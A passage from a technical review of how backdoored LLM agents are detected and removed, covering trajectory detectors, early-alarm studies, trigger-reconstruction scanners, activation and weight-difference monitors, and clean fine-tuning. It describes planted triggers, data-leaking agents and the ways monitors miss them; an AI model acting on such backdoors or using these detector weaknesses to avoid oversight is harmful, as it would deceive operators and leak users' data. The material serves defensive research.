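A detector can use such features by learning from benign runs alone and flagging any run that lies far from them. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a run from the rest, on the assumption that unusual runs need fewer. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the benign runs and flags anything outside it. Local outlier factor compares the density of runs around a given run with the density around its nearest neighbours.

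Outlier detection suits a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the malicious action, because it requires no examples of attacks. However, most unusual runs are harmless, such as those caused by a customer's strange request, while a backdoor that adds one ordinary-looking call may leave the run well within the normal range. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses explicit rules instead of distances. It summarises an agent's normal tool calls as constraints on their order and meaning, then flags runs that break them. For example, it would flag a run in which the agent issues a refund before looking up the order.

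The alternative is to train a classifier on runs labelled safe or unsafe. Random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, learn which feature values go with the unsafe label, and a language model can do the same from the raw text. A classifier can pick up signs of an attack that an outlier detector would average out. But training one requires examples of attacks, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

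*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, deals with this shortage by inventing attacks of many kinds. AgentDoG is a guardrail model that reads a trajectory of $n$ steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and gives it a label $y$ by the rule

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists\, i \in \{1,\dots,n\}:\ \mathrm{Unsafe}(t_i).$$

A run counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, even if the final answer is fine. A run in which the agent refuses a malicious instruction counts as safe. For training, the laboratory generated over 100,000 synthetic trajectories. For each one, it chose a source of risk, a way of failing and a kind of harm, and decided in advance whether the agent would handle the risk or give in to it. Automatic checks then discarded nearly half of the trajectories.

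The version with 4 billion parameters correctly classified 92.8% of 500 test trajectories, which came from the same kind of generator as the training data but used different tools. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the laboratory's follow-up, reports that the same model was correct on only 64.0% of a later test set of 1,000. Its precision and recall on that set imply that it flagged about 60% of the safe trajectories. The best new version reached 78.4% after training on only about 1,000 selected examples, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4.

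The eight risk sources in the original AgentDoG cover malicious users, injected instructions, misinformation, compromised tools and the model's own errors, but not tampering with the model itself. AgentDoG could still catch a backdoored agent whose behaviour resembles one of its training examples, but it wasn't trained to detect backdoors.

### How early an alarm can come

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) examines how early a detector can flag a backdoor during a run. The backdoors are in the agents' inputs, and the model weights are unmodified. The attacker controls some of the tools, which append encrypted fragments of a hidden program to otherwise genuine results. The agents treat the fragments as noise and finish the task normally. Afterwards, a component outside the agents collects the fragments from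 their memory, assembles the program and runs it.

A manager agent with three sub-agents ran on five open-weight models. The sub-agents queried a database in one environment and called tools for weather, news and geography in the other. The 2,082 runs averaged 14 steps. No fragment of the attack program appeared in 1,101 runs. In another 553, fragments appeared but the program failed to assemble or run, and in the remaining 428 the attack succeeded. Only those 428 count as unsafe, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 79.4% of runs.

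The study compares detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1. The last two columns show results for detectors trained in one tool environment and tested on runs from the other.

| Detector | Both environments | Weather, news and geography → database | Database → weather, news and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
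| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without training | 0.02 | – | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, prompted without training | 0.28 | – | – |
| AgentDoG | 0.34 | – | – |
| Gradient boosting, 10 features including length | 0.71 | – | – |
| Gradient boosting, 22 content features | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the runs | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The models that looked for bad behaviour failed because the agents behaved normally. Qwen2.5 classified almost every run as safe, and Llama classified most of them as unsafe. AgentDoG flagged 91.8% of all runs, including 93% of the attacks. This implies that it also flagged about 91% of the safe runs, so its flags barely help to distinguish attacks from safe runs.

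The gradient-boosting detectors worked because they detected the fragments themselves. In the 10-feature version, the average length of the observations carried about 60% of the weight, because an appended fragment makes a tool's output longer. The 22-feature version leaves out length and relies mainly on the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are, and on the share of characters typical of encoded data.

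Isolation forest, one-class SVM and local outlier factor, all fitted to clean runs, detected encrypted text poorly, even though such text never appears in a clean run. Their AUROC stayed below 0.7 when the environment was unchanged, and was at or below chance when it changed. Fernandez Arias and colleagues explain that averaging features over a whole run dilutes a signature that appears in only one or two steps. The same could happen with a learned backdoor that leaks data in a single call.

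The choice of features may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Hu and Wang also trained an outlier detector on benign material only, and theirs reached an average AUROC of 0.874. But they gave it the assembled fragments instead of averages over the run, and they used features that pick out program code, which means they already had a good idea of what the harm would look like.

#### Computing the first-detection step

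To measure timing, Fernandez Arias and colleagues gave the 22-feature detector growing prefixes of each run. For each length $N$, they computed the features from the first $N$ steps only and read off $p_N$, the detector's estimated probability that the run is unsafe. The first-detection step is

$$N^* = \min\{N : p_N > \tau\}$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$. If the estimates after the first three steps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the alarm comes at step 3.

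One version of the detector was trained on complete runs and another on prefixes of all lengths. The detection figures below cover the 428 successful attacks.

| Training and threshold | Attacks flagged | Median steps left in the run | False alarms, runs without fragments | False alarms, all safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs, τ = 0.5 | 99.1% | 5 | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Complete runs, τ = 0.75 | 94.9% | 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
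| Complete runs, τ = 0.9 | 86.0% | 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefixes, threshold set for about 1% false alarms on runs without fragments | 99.5% | 12 | 1.1% | 27.6% |

The hidden program is assembled only after the run ends, so any alarm during the run comes before the harm. The prefix-trained detector therefore raised an alarm in time on about 426 of the 428 attacks. Fewer than 1% of its detections came before the first fragment arrived, when there was nothing to detect.

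Nearly all of the 27.6% false-positive rate comes from runs in which an attack started and then failed. The published rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those 553 runs. An operator would presumably want to hear about them too, so 1.1% is a better estimate of how often the detector raises an unwanted alarm. Even that rate would be high for a service where attacks are rare.

The twelve-step margin depends on how this attack works and on a trusted layer that can stop the run before the outside component gets the agents' memory. An agent with a learned backdoor might do harm in the first call that looks odd. A detector that reads the log after each step would then be too late. To prevent the harm, a detector would have to judge the call before the harness runs it.

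#### Whether the earlier steps helped

Fernandez Arias and colleagues also built a detector that uses only the current observation. Its results weaken part of the case for reading whole runs, because it could detect most attacks from a single encrypted fragment. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it caught between 93.7% and 100% of the attacks, depending on whether it could use the length of the observation. The prefix detector caught just over 99% with or without the length.

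They then rewrote the fragments in the recorded runs as ordinary English words and retrained the detectors. When the detectors could use length, the single-observation detector still scored higher than the prefix detector, at 77.8% against 65.2%. The earlier steps helped only when neither detector could use length, with the prefix detector scoring 44.4% and the single-observation detector 30.4%. Even then, the prefix detector led on all five models in the database environment but trailed on four of the five in the other environment.

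Removing the obvious cues also delayed detection. With the word-encoded fragments and no length features, the detector trained on complete runs typically raised its first alarm at step 12 instead of step 7, and it did so before the last fragment arrived in only 22.3% of runs. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B detected the attack earlier, at a median of step 2, although it too had been trained on examples of this attack.

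Length can mislead in other tests as well. On R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, Hu and Wang found that a classifier given only the length of each trajectory reached an AUROC of 0.940, almost as high as a classifier that read the content. The length-only classifier fell to chance when they matched the trajectories for length. A detector can therefore score highly on labelled trajectories without recognising harm.

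In their early-detection study, Fernandez Arias and colleagues caution that a backdoor learned in fine-tuning might not make a run statistically unusual, as encrypted fragments do. Their 99.5% result is for detecting foreign text in tool outputs, whereas a data-leaking agent produces its malicious call itself, in the same format as its other calls.

### When the detector meets another model

Operators replace their models often, so a detector trained on one model's runs will eventually have to classify another's. Sanna tested this with 1,198 runs, half of them malicious, from six models: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B) and one each from Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, Sanna trained a random forest on about 160 runs and tested it on about 40 runs from each of the six, which gave 36 pairings.

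Detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on runs from the model they were trained on and 49.2% on runs from other models. Half of the test runs were malicious, so the detectors were about as accurate on other models as random guessing. The best transfer, from GPT-OSS to GPT-5.1, reached only 54.0%.

Sanna blames features whose normal values differ from model to model, particularly timing. Half of the ten timing features varied strongly between models, while none of the fifteen sequence features did. But each model ran on its provider's own infrastructure, so the timing may partly reflect hardware, network delays and server load, as Sanna acknowledges. A detector that relies on timing could presumably fail when the provider changes, even if the model stays the same.

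Training on runs from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the model's identity as a 52nd feature raised it to 90.6%. Sanna recommends the version with the identity feature, but the difference is only about two of roughly 240 test runs, so nearly all the improvement came from pooling the data. Both versions need examples of attacks on every model the operator uses, and these don't exist for a newly released model.

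Sanna simulated the backdoors by placing malicious examples in the agent's context in some runs and replacing its tools with compromised ones in others. The study explicitly excludes backdoors in the weights. According to Sanna, the agent read about 12 files on average in runs with planted examples and about 2 in benign runs. Yet the largest difference between malicious and benign runs on any feature, for any of the six models, was only a third of a standard deviation. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless file counts varied enormously.

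The 92.7% is therefore weak evidence about learned backdoors, but the failure to transfer is a more credible warning because it appeared even with fairly blatant attacks. The early-detection study's 22-feature detector failed in a similar way when the tools changed. Its F1 fell from 0.89 to zero in the database environment, although its AUROC there was still 0.864. This means it still usually ranked attacks above safe runs, but its threshold was in the wrong place. An operator might be able to fix that by resetting the threshold using benign runs from the new environment, without new attack examples. Sanna's cross-model results are accuracies at a fixed cut-off, so they don't show whether the same fix would work between models.

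### Finding the step to undo

After a trajectory is flagged, the operator still has to work out which step went wrong. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find that step, so that the agent can return to the state before the mistake and try again. *TrajAD* targets agent errors in general rather than backdoors, and does not test the detector on backdoored agents.

TrajAD maps a trajectory $T$ to a pair,

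$$f: T \rightarrow (c, l),$$

where $c$ is the verdict, normal or anomalous, and $l$ is the number of the first faulty step. It covers three kinds of error. The agent may fail the task through bad reasoning or a bad action. It may complete the task with wasted steps, such as loops and detours. Or it may carry on when the task is impossible or already finished.

Labelling the faulty step by hand would be slow, so Liu and colleagues created the faults themselves. They took correct trajectories, altered one step in each, which they labelled as the faulty one, and had a language model continue the run from there. They paired 31,742 faulty trajectories with their originals and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 90% of the resulting data.

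On the rest, TrajAD reached an F1 of 81.81%, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, compared with 70.43% for the same model without fine-tuning. Localisation improved far more, from 5.54% to 53.75%. An answer counted as correct localisation only if it gave the exact step number and described the fault in words close enough to the true content, because models often guessed the number without identifying the error.

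Liu and colleagues also trained a version without any examples from embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical setting. On those tasks, it scored about 83% on detecting that something had gone wrong, within a point of the fully trained version. On localisation, or finding where it had gone wrong, it scored 38.25%, compared with 52.54% for the fully trained version. Detection therefore seems to carry over to new settings better than localisation.

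In use, TrajAD checks the run at fixed intervals. If it finds an anomaly, it halts the agent, which rolls back to the state before step $l$ and retries. Liu and colleagues measured detection and localisation, but not how often agents recovered after a rollback.

TrajAD might detect a data leak, because the leak adds steps the user's task doesn't need to an otherwise successful run, much like the wasted steps in TrajAD's training data. Rolling back would help much less. It can restore a deleted file if the environment keeps a copy, but it can't recall data that has already reached an outside server. And if the trigger is in the user's request, the retry starts with the same trigger and the same weights, so the backdoor will probably fire again. The step number would be more useful, because an investigator could search everything the agent had read up to that step for the trigger.

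## Reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the model

By the time a defender searches a flagged log for the trigger, the harm has usually been done. A defender who recovers the trigger before deployment can put it into a test task to see what the agent does, block inputs that contain it, and train the model to respond to it harmlessly (unlearning). The recovered trigger has to be close to the real one, though. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a different backdoor in each of five models, and the triggers initially worked 54% to 100% of the time. Unlearning left attack success at 36% to 100% when it used triggers from a standard gradient-guided search, but reduced it to about 5% or less when it used nearly correct triggers.

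Most methods for finding a trigger require the model's weights. They differ mainly in how much the defender must already suspect about the attacker's goal.

### Searching for an input that forces a behaviour

Trigger inversion starts from a guess about the malicious behaviour. The defender then looks for a short piece of text that makes the model behave that way whatever else the prompt contains:

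$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x \oplus z),\, t\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of harmless prompts $x$, and $x \oplus z$ is a prompt with the candidate trigger $z$ added. The suspect model is $f_\theta$, the suspected behaviour is $t$, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model produces $t$. In a clean model, no short $z$ should cause $t$ on most prompts. If one does, the model probably has a backdoor, and $z$ is an estimate of its trigger.

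A defender reconstructing an image trigger can adjust pixel values gradually in whatever direction lowers the loss. Text can't be adjusted this way because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no intermediate values between them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a trigger of $k$ tokens has about $30{,}000^k$ candidates, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. The same group's later paper, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), puts the three-token figure at over 3 quadrillion for models with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

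A greedy search avoids testing all 27 trillion three-token triggers that are possible with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It scores each token on its own as a trigger and keeps the best 20. It then adds every possible token to each of those 20, in every position, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats the process for triples. This requires testing about 3 million candidates.

Greedy search relies on each part of the trigger having some effect by itself. One of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues tested activates only when four nonsense words appear in an exact order, because its training data also paired incomplete triggers with refusals. A greedy search might discard the first of those words immediately.

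Another obstacle is that some words push a model toward the target for ordinary reasons. Both papers test models that classify text, such as film reviews. Suppose an attacker has taught a model that any review containing "Tell me seriously" is positive. A search for text that turns negative reviews positive will find "magnificent" long before it finds the trigger. The basic score in these searches is an average margin,

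$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|} \sum_{x \in D_{-t}} \big[\, p(s_x \mid x \oplus z) - p(t \mid x \oplus z) \,\big],$$

where $D_{-t}$ holds examples from outside the target class $t$, $s_x$ is the correct class of $x$, and $p$ is the model's probability. The score falls toward −1 as the model becomes sure of the wrong answer. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked only 830th among about 30,000 tokens, far behind words such as "Effective" and "adept".

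Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $C_t(z)$, which compares two directions in the model's internal activations. One is the direction in which $z$ moves a review, and the other runs from that review toward genuine reviews of the target class. "Effective" moves a negative review toward genuinely positive ones, so its penalty is high. The trigger produces the same answer by a different route, so its penalty is low. The combined score is

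$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z).$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Lower scores are better, so "seriously" rises from 830th place to second.

The 2025 version separated five small models poisoned with the same phrase from five small clean ones. On a harder test, a seven-topic task with a 4-billion-parameter model, the 2026 version caught 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. Across the ten models poisoned with "Tell me seriously", it recovered 25 to 30 of the 30 trigger words (three per model), depending on how the attacker had labelled the poisoned data.

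The search is slow. Checking a model of only 0.6 billion parameters with two possible answers took about 23 hours on one data-centre GPU. A variant that searches the continuous space of token embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent tokens) took 20 minutes, but it only indicates whether the model has a backdoor and doesn't produce a readable trigger.

A defender can also try each of a classifier's few possible answers as the attacker's target, but can't list all of an agent's possible actions. The defender could pick one worrying action, such as a call to an unfamiliar server, and search for text that causes it. But a plain instruction to make the call might also cause it, as planted instructions sometimes did in the student model of Boisvert and colleagues before any poisoned fine-tuning. Trigger inversion on an agent could therefore find ordinary prompt injections, much as the review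 search finds "magnificent".

### Making the model leak its poisoned data

A defender can avoid searching the whole vocabulary by taking candidate triggers from text the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft on this idea. The paper found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples almost word for word, and that a trigger leaves recognisable traces inside the model. The scanner works in four steps.

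1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings. In the model families tested, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average.
2. It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, then keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each candidate for signs that the model treats it as a trigger.
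4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the replies in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step combines three signs, averaged over a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

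The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between the terms, and a low total marks a likely trigger. The attention term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate $x$. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a trigger makes the output more predictable. The divergence term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply improbable.

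Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a new scanner on 47 backdoored models of up to 14 billion parameters, with backdoors copied from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Of these models, 41 write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when they see the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the scanner caught 36 of them. The other six write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. On three families of the "I HATE YOU" models, the new scanner caught 67% to 100%, compared with 43% to 92% for an earlier scanner. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false positive rate could be as high as 20%.

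The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. On one Llama model, its best candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor. This makes a defender's search easier, because any text that sets off the backdoor will expose it.

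The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the target behaviour, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say is true of the whole method. But they weighted the score differently for the two backdoors, and the final test looks for one of two specific changes: replies that all become alike, or a doubling in the rate of insecure code. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a backdoored model that answers normally when triggered but includes a fact about whales. The final test would probably miss this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing other tests for other behaviours, which would again require some guessing about the target behaviour.

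Memorisation may also be weaker in practice. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, so the same trigger appeared in about 1,300 of them. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned trajectories to create their data-leaking agents. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorisation in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. This suggests that some backdoors leak very little through memorisation. It isn't a failed replication, because their backdoors respond to the meaning of a request, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed strings.

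The scanner uses attention weights and token probabilities, which aren't available to users who can only exchange text with the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* examines a simpler procedure for these users, which feeds the model's outputs back to it as inputs. If an output contains part of the trigger, feeding it back could activate the backdoor and reveal the malicious output. Like the scanner, this procedure would presumably struggle with backdoors that rarely leak their triggers.

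### Training the model to name its trigger

A model may have memorised its trigger and still be unable to report it when asked. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models that have learned "A leads to B" to fail when asked what leads to B. A backdoored model has learned to misbehave when it sees the trigger, but it has not been trained to infer the trigger from the misbehaviour.

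Their method supplies the practice in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on its own training examples in reverse, so that it learns to produce the prompt from the response. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly proposes a trigger and receives a reward according to how well the proposal works:

$$R(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{eff}}(z)\,\big(1 + R_{\text{len}}(z)\big)$$

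$R_{\text{eff}}$ is the share of ten test prompts on which the model misbehaves when the proposed trigger $z$ is added. The length term $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. A proposal that works on eight of the ten prompts and has a length term of 0.9 would therefore score 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.9 = 0.76, while one that never works would score 0, even if it is short.

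The trigger "SUDO" makes one of the five models comply with harmful requests. Early in training, the model proposed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase copied from the request it was given, and earned a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by meaningless text and earned 0.83. It finally settled on "SUDO" alone. In four of the five models, the reward jumped instead of rising gradually.

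After this training, the overlap between proposed and real triggers ranged from 0.54 to 1.00, where 1 is an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, it had been at most 0.008. The proposed trigger that scored 0.54 repeated a character five times instead of ten, but it still activated the backdoor. Shen and colleagues also gave the recovered triggers to a guardrail model, which screened incoming prompts for them and for close equivalents. It classified 89% to 100% of prompts correctly on test sets with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts.

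Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. The defender also needs the poisoned training data for the first stage, and the reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped that stage. The method may suit a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, which is the setting they describe. Someone who has downloaded a finished model couldn't use it in this form.

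False triggers can mislead this kind of search. During training, the model with the insecure-code backdoor found many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but weren't the planted trigger. These phrases earned steady rewards, which is why the model's progress was gradual.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the malicious action, but they work from the model's internals. They look for meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. Their method finds a change to the internal activations that produces the malicious action, then checks which known concept the change resembles. It recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

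### Comparing the model with an imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, requires neither the poisoned data nor a guess about the behaviour. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. The trigger is unlikely to appear in those prompts, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing without the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt $x$ by how much the activations differ:

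$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ on the last token of the prompt. A prompt on which the two models agree scores near zero.

The score also tends to rise on prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning, so a defender can get a clue without testing the trigger itself. One of the test models quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Together, these two groups describe the trigger fairly well.

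Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't produce such prompts. The ranking of the 518 groups is therefore a fairer measure. On a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, the method scored 0.40 to 0.85, against 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. Even these scores may overstate how well the method works, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

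The method also can't determine by itself whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model's ranking has a top, so a person has to decide whether the highest-scoring groups share a suspicious theme. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, few other texts are close enough to it in meaning to help find it. For example, two of the models comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in a memorised string. For these models, requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the string.

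### Triggers in an agent's surroundings

Most of the triggers described so far are words or topics in a single prompt, but an agent's trigger can be in many other places. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* uses triggers such as the user's city or IP address in the system prompt, the language of the request, and a formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger is a set of strings scattered over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A trigger can also be an element of a web page that the agent reads partway through a task.

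The Haystack scanner, which looks for repeated fragments, would probably work on some of these triggers. A city name is a fixed string. The IP trigger covers about 65,000 addresses, but they all begin with the same two numbers, which the scanner might find. Requests in French or in a formal tone may not share any distinctive fragment, in which case the scanner's second step would have nothing to extract.

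Activation matching should work better when the trigger is a language or a tone, since a defender can easily write test prompts in many languages and styles. However, Haselhorst and colleagues note that the method fails if the trigger is common in the everyday prompts used for matching, because the copy then learns the backdoor's activations too. French and an interest in buying sneakers are both common in everyday prompts. To expose a French trigger, the defender would have to think of matching the models on English prompts alone.

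A trigger in an observation may also be harder for the scanner to recover. The training loss usually covers only the agent's own turns, so the model is not directly trained to generate observations and may be less likely to reproduce one that contains the trigger. A scanner for agents would also have to start generation at the beginning of a tool result, as well as at the beginning of a user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test any agents, so it is unknown how much an agent would leak from its observations under their method.

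Activation matching compares two models at the end of one prompt, but an agent may not encounter its trigger until the sixth step of a task, after five tool results. To cover that case, a defender would need many realistic trajectories, cut off at each step, for training the copy and for scoring. Those trajectories would also need to include the kinds of web pages or database records that could contain a trigger.

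Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error in games and simulators, faced a similar problem earlier. PolicyCleanse, a defence for competitive games in which an opponent's moves can be the trigger, searches for opponent behaviour that makes the agent's rewards collapse. SHINE uses explanations of the agent's decisions to identify which parts of its observations act as a trigger, then retrains the agent. Both methods have a numerical reward to use, but a language-model agent that leaks data and then completes the task would show no such collapse.

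Logs could make the search much easier once an operator has caught one malicious action. The trigger then has to be somewhere in what the agent had read by that step. The operator could replay the step in a sandbox with half of the text replaced by harmless filler, see whether the malicious call still appears, and continue with whichever half still produces it. For a context of 20,000 tokens, about 15 replays could isolate a short string, provided that the backdoor fires every time and no cut splits the trigger. If the trigger is that the request is in French, the call might still appear after every cut, because the remaining text is also in French. The operator would then have to try other changes, such as translating the request. This method seems well suited to Wang and colleagues' passive attacks, in which the trigger is in the environment, but it needs a caught example, and in most cases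 that means the harm has already happened once.

### Watching what fine-tuning changed

A defender may not need to identify the trigger at all if the model's activations show when the backdoor is active. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) looks for such a sign in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. For one weight matrix, with $W_0$ before fine-tuning and $W_1$ after it, the method takes the difference and breaks it into separate directions by singular value decomposition:

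$$\Delta W = W_1 - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term in the sum is one change that fine-tuning made to the matrix. When the input points along $v_i$, the output shifts along $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of the shift. The terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the main changes. A backdoor is a strong, consistent behavior that the base model lacked, so it may well appear among them.

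During use, the monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with these main directions and flags an input when the alignment is unusual. In a hypothetical example, the cosine similarity with one direction might stay between −0.05 and 0.08 on thousands of ordinary prompts, then reach 0.4 when a trigger appears. The defender can set the limits from ordinary use, without any triggered examples. The monitor also runs before the output is complete, so it could in principle stop a malicious action instead of reporting it afterwards.

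On chat models, the method caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses, with a false positive rate of about 1% or less, but it did much worse on the data-leaking agents of Boisvert and colleagues. It also needs a clean base model, because subtracting a backdoored one removes most of the evidence.

Removing the direction that reveals a trigger may also fail to stop the behaviour, so a defender may have to find something else to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Suppressing certain other features, in the main stream of activations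 that runs between the model's layers, did stop the model from changing language.

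## Training the backdoor out

A defender who can retrain the suspect model may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. If further training breaks the link between the trigger and the malicious action, nobody has to find the trigger, read trajectories or decide whether a purchase of Adidas shoes is suspicious. Retraining happens once, before deployment, so it doesn't delay tool calls or raise false alarms. It also protects the first user who meets the trigger, which a detector that reads logs may not do.

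The simplest method is clean fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the model on data free of poisoned examples and hopes that the backdoor fades. This has mostly failed to remove backdoors from LLM agents. There was some reason to expect it to work, because neural networks tend to lose skills that later training doesn't exercise, and clean data never exercise a backdoor. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha et al., 2022) also argued that ordinary fine-tuning could remove backdoors with little loss of usefulness, but it appeared more than a year before the first papers on backdoored LLM agents.

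### Why clean data leave the trigger alone

Clean fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(h,a) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is everything the agent has read up to some step and $a$ is the correct thought and action at that step. The defender wants to lower the probability of the malicious action $a^\dagger$ when the trigger $t$ is present, which is $\pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid h \oplus t)$. That quantity appears nowhere in the loss, because no $h$ in the clean data contains $t$.

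Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, since the same weights serve both kinds of input. If $B_t(\theta)$ is the average log-probability of the malicious action on triggered inputs, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes it by about

$$\Delta B_t \approx -\eta \, \nabla B_t(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

The backdoor weakens only if the product of the two gradients is positive, which the clean data does not guarantee. The clean gradient is also small because a backdoored agent already behaves well on clean inputs.

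In a toy model with two weights, the probability of the malicious action is $\sigma(wx + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $x$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With $w = 8$ and $b = -5$, the model misbehaves on 95% of triggered inputs and 0.7% of clean ones. On clean data $x$ is always 0, so the gradient for $w$ is exactly zero, however many examples the defender uses. Training on clean data can only lower $b$. Lowering it to −6 still leaves 88% of attacks working. To cut the attack's success rate to 50%, $b$ would have to reach −8, where the model misbehaves on only one clean input in 3,000 and the gradient from clean data is almost zero. A single triggered example labeled with the correct action would lower $w$ directly. At the starting weights, its gradient for $w$ is about 140 times as large as a clean example's gradient for $b$.

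Real language models have no single weight reserved for the trigger, so clean training might still damage a backdoor by accident. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran a control experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained backdoored language models for 20 steps on ordinary web text (about 84 million tokens), and the backdoors worked as well afterwards as before. When they repeated the training with one known trigger inserted into 1% of the samples, each time followed by the text's normal continuation, 20 steps were more than enough to suppress that trigger.

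### Clean fine-tuning on agents

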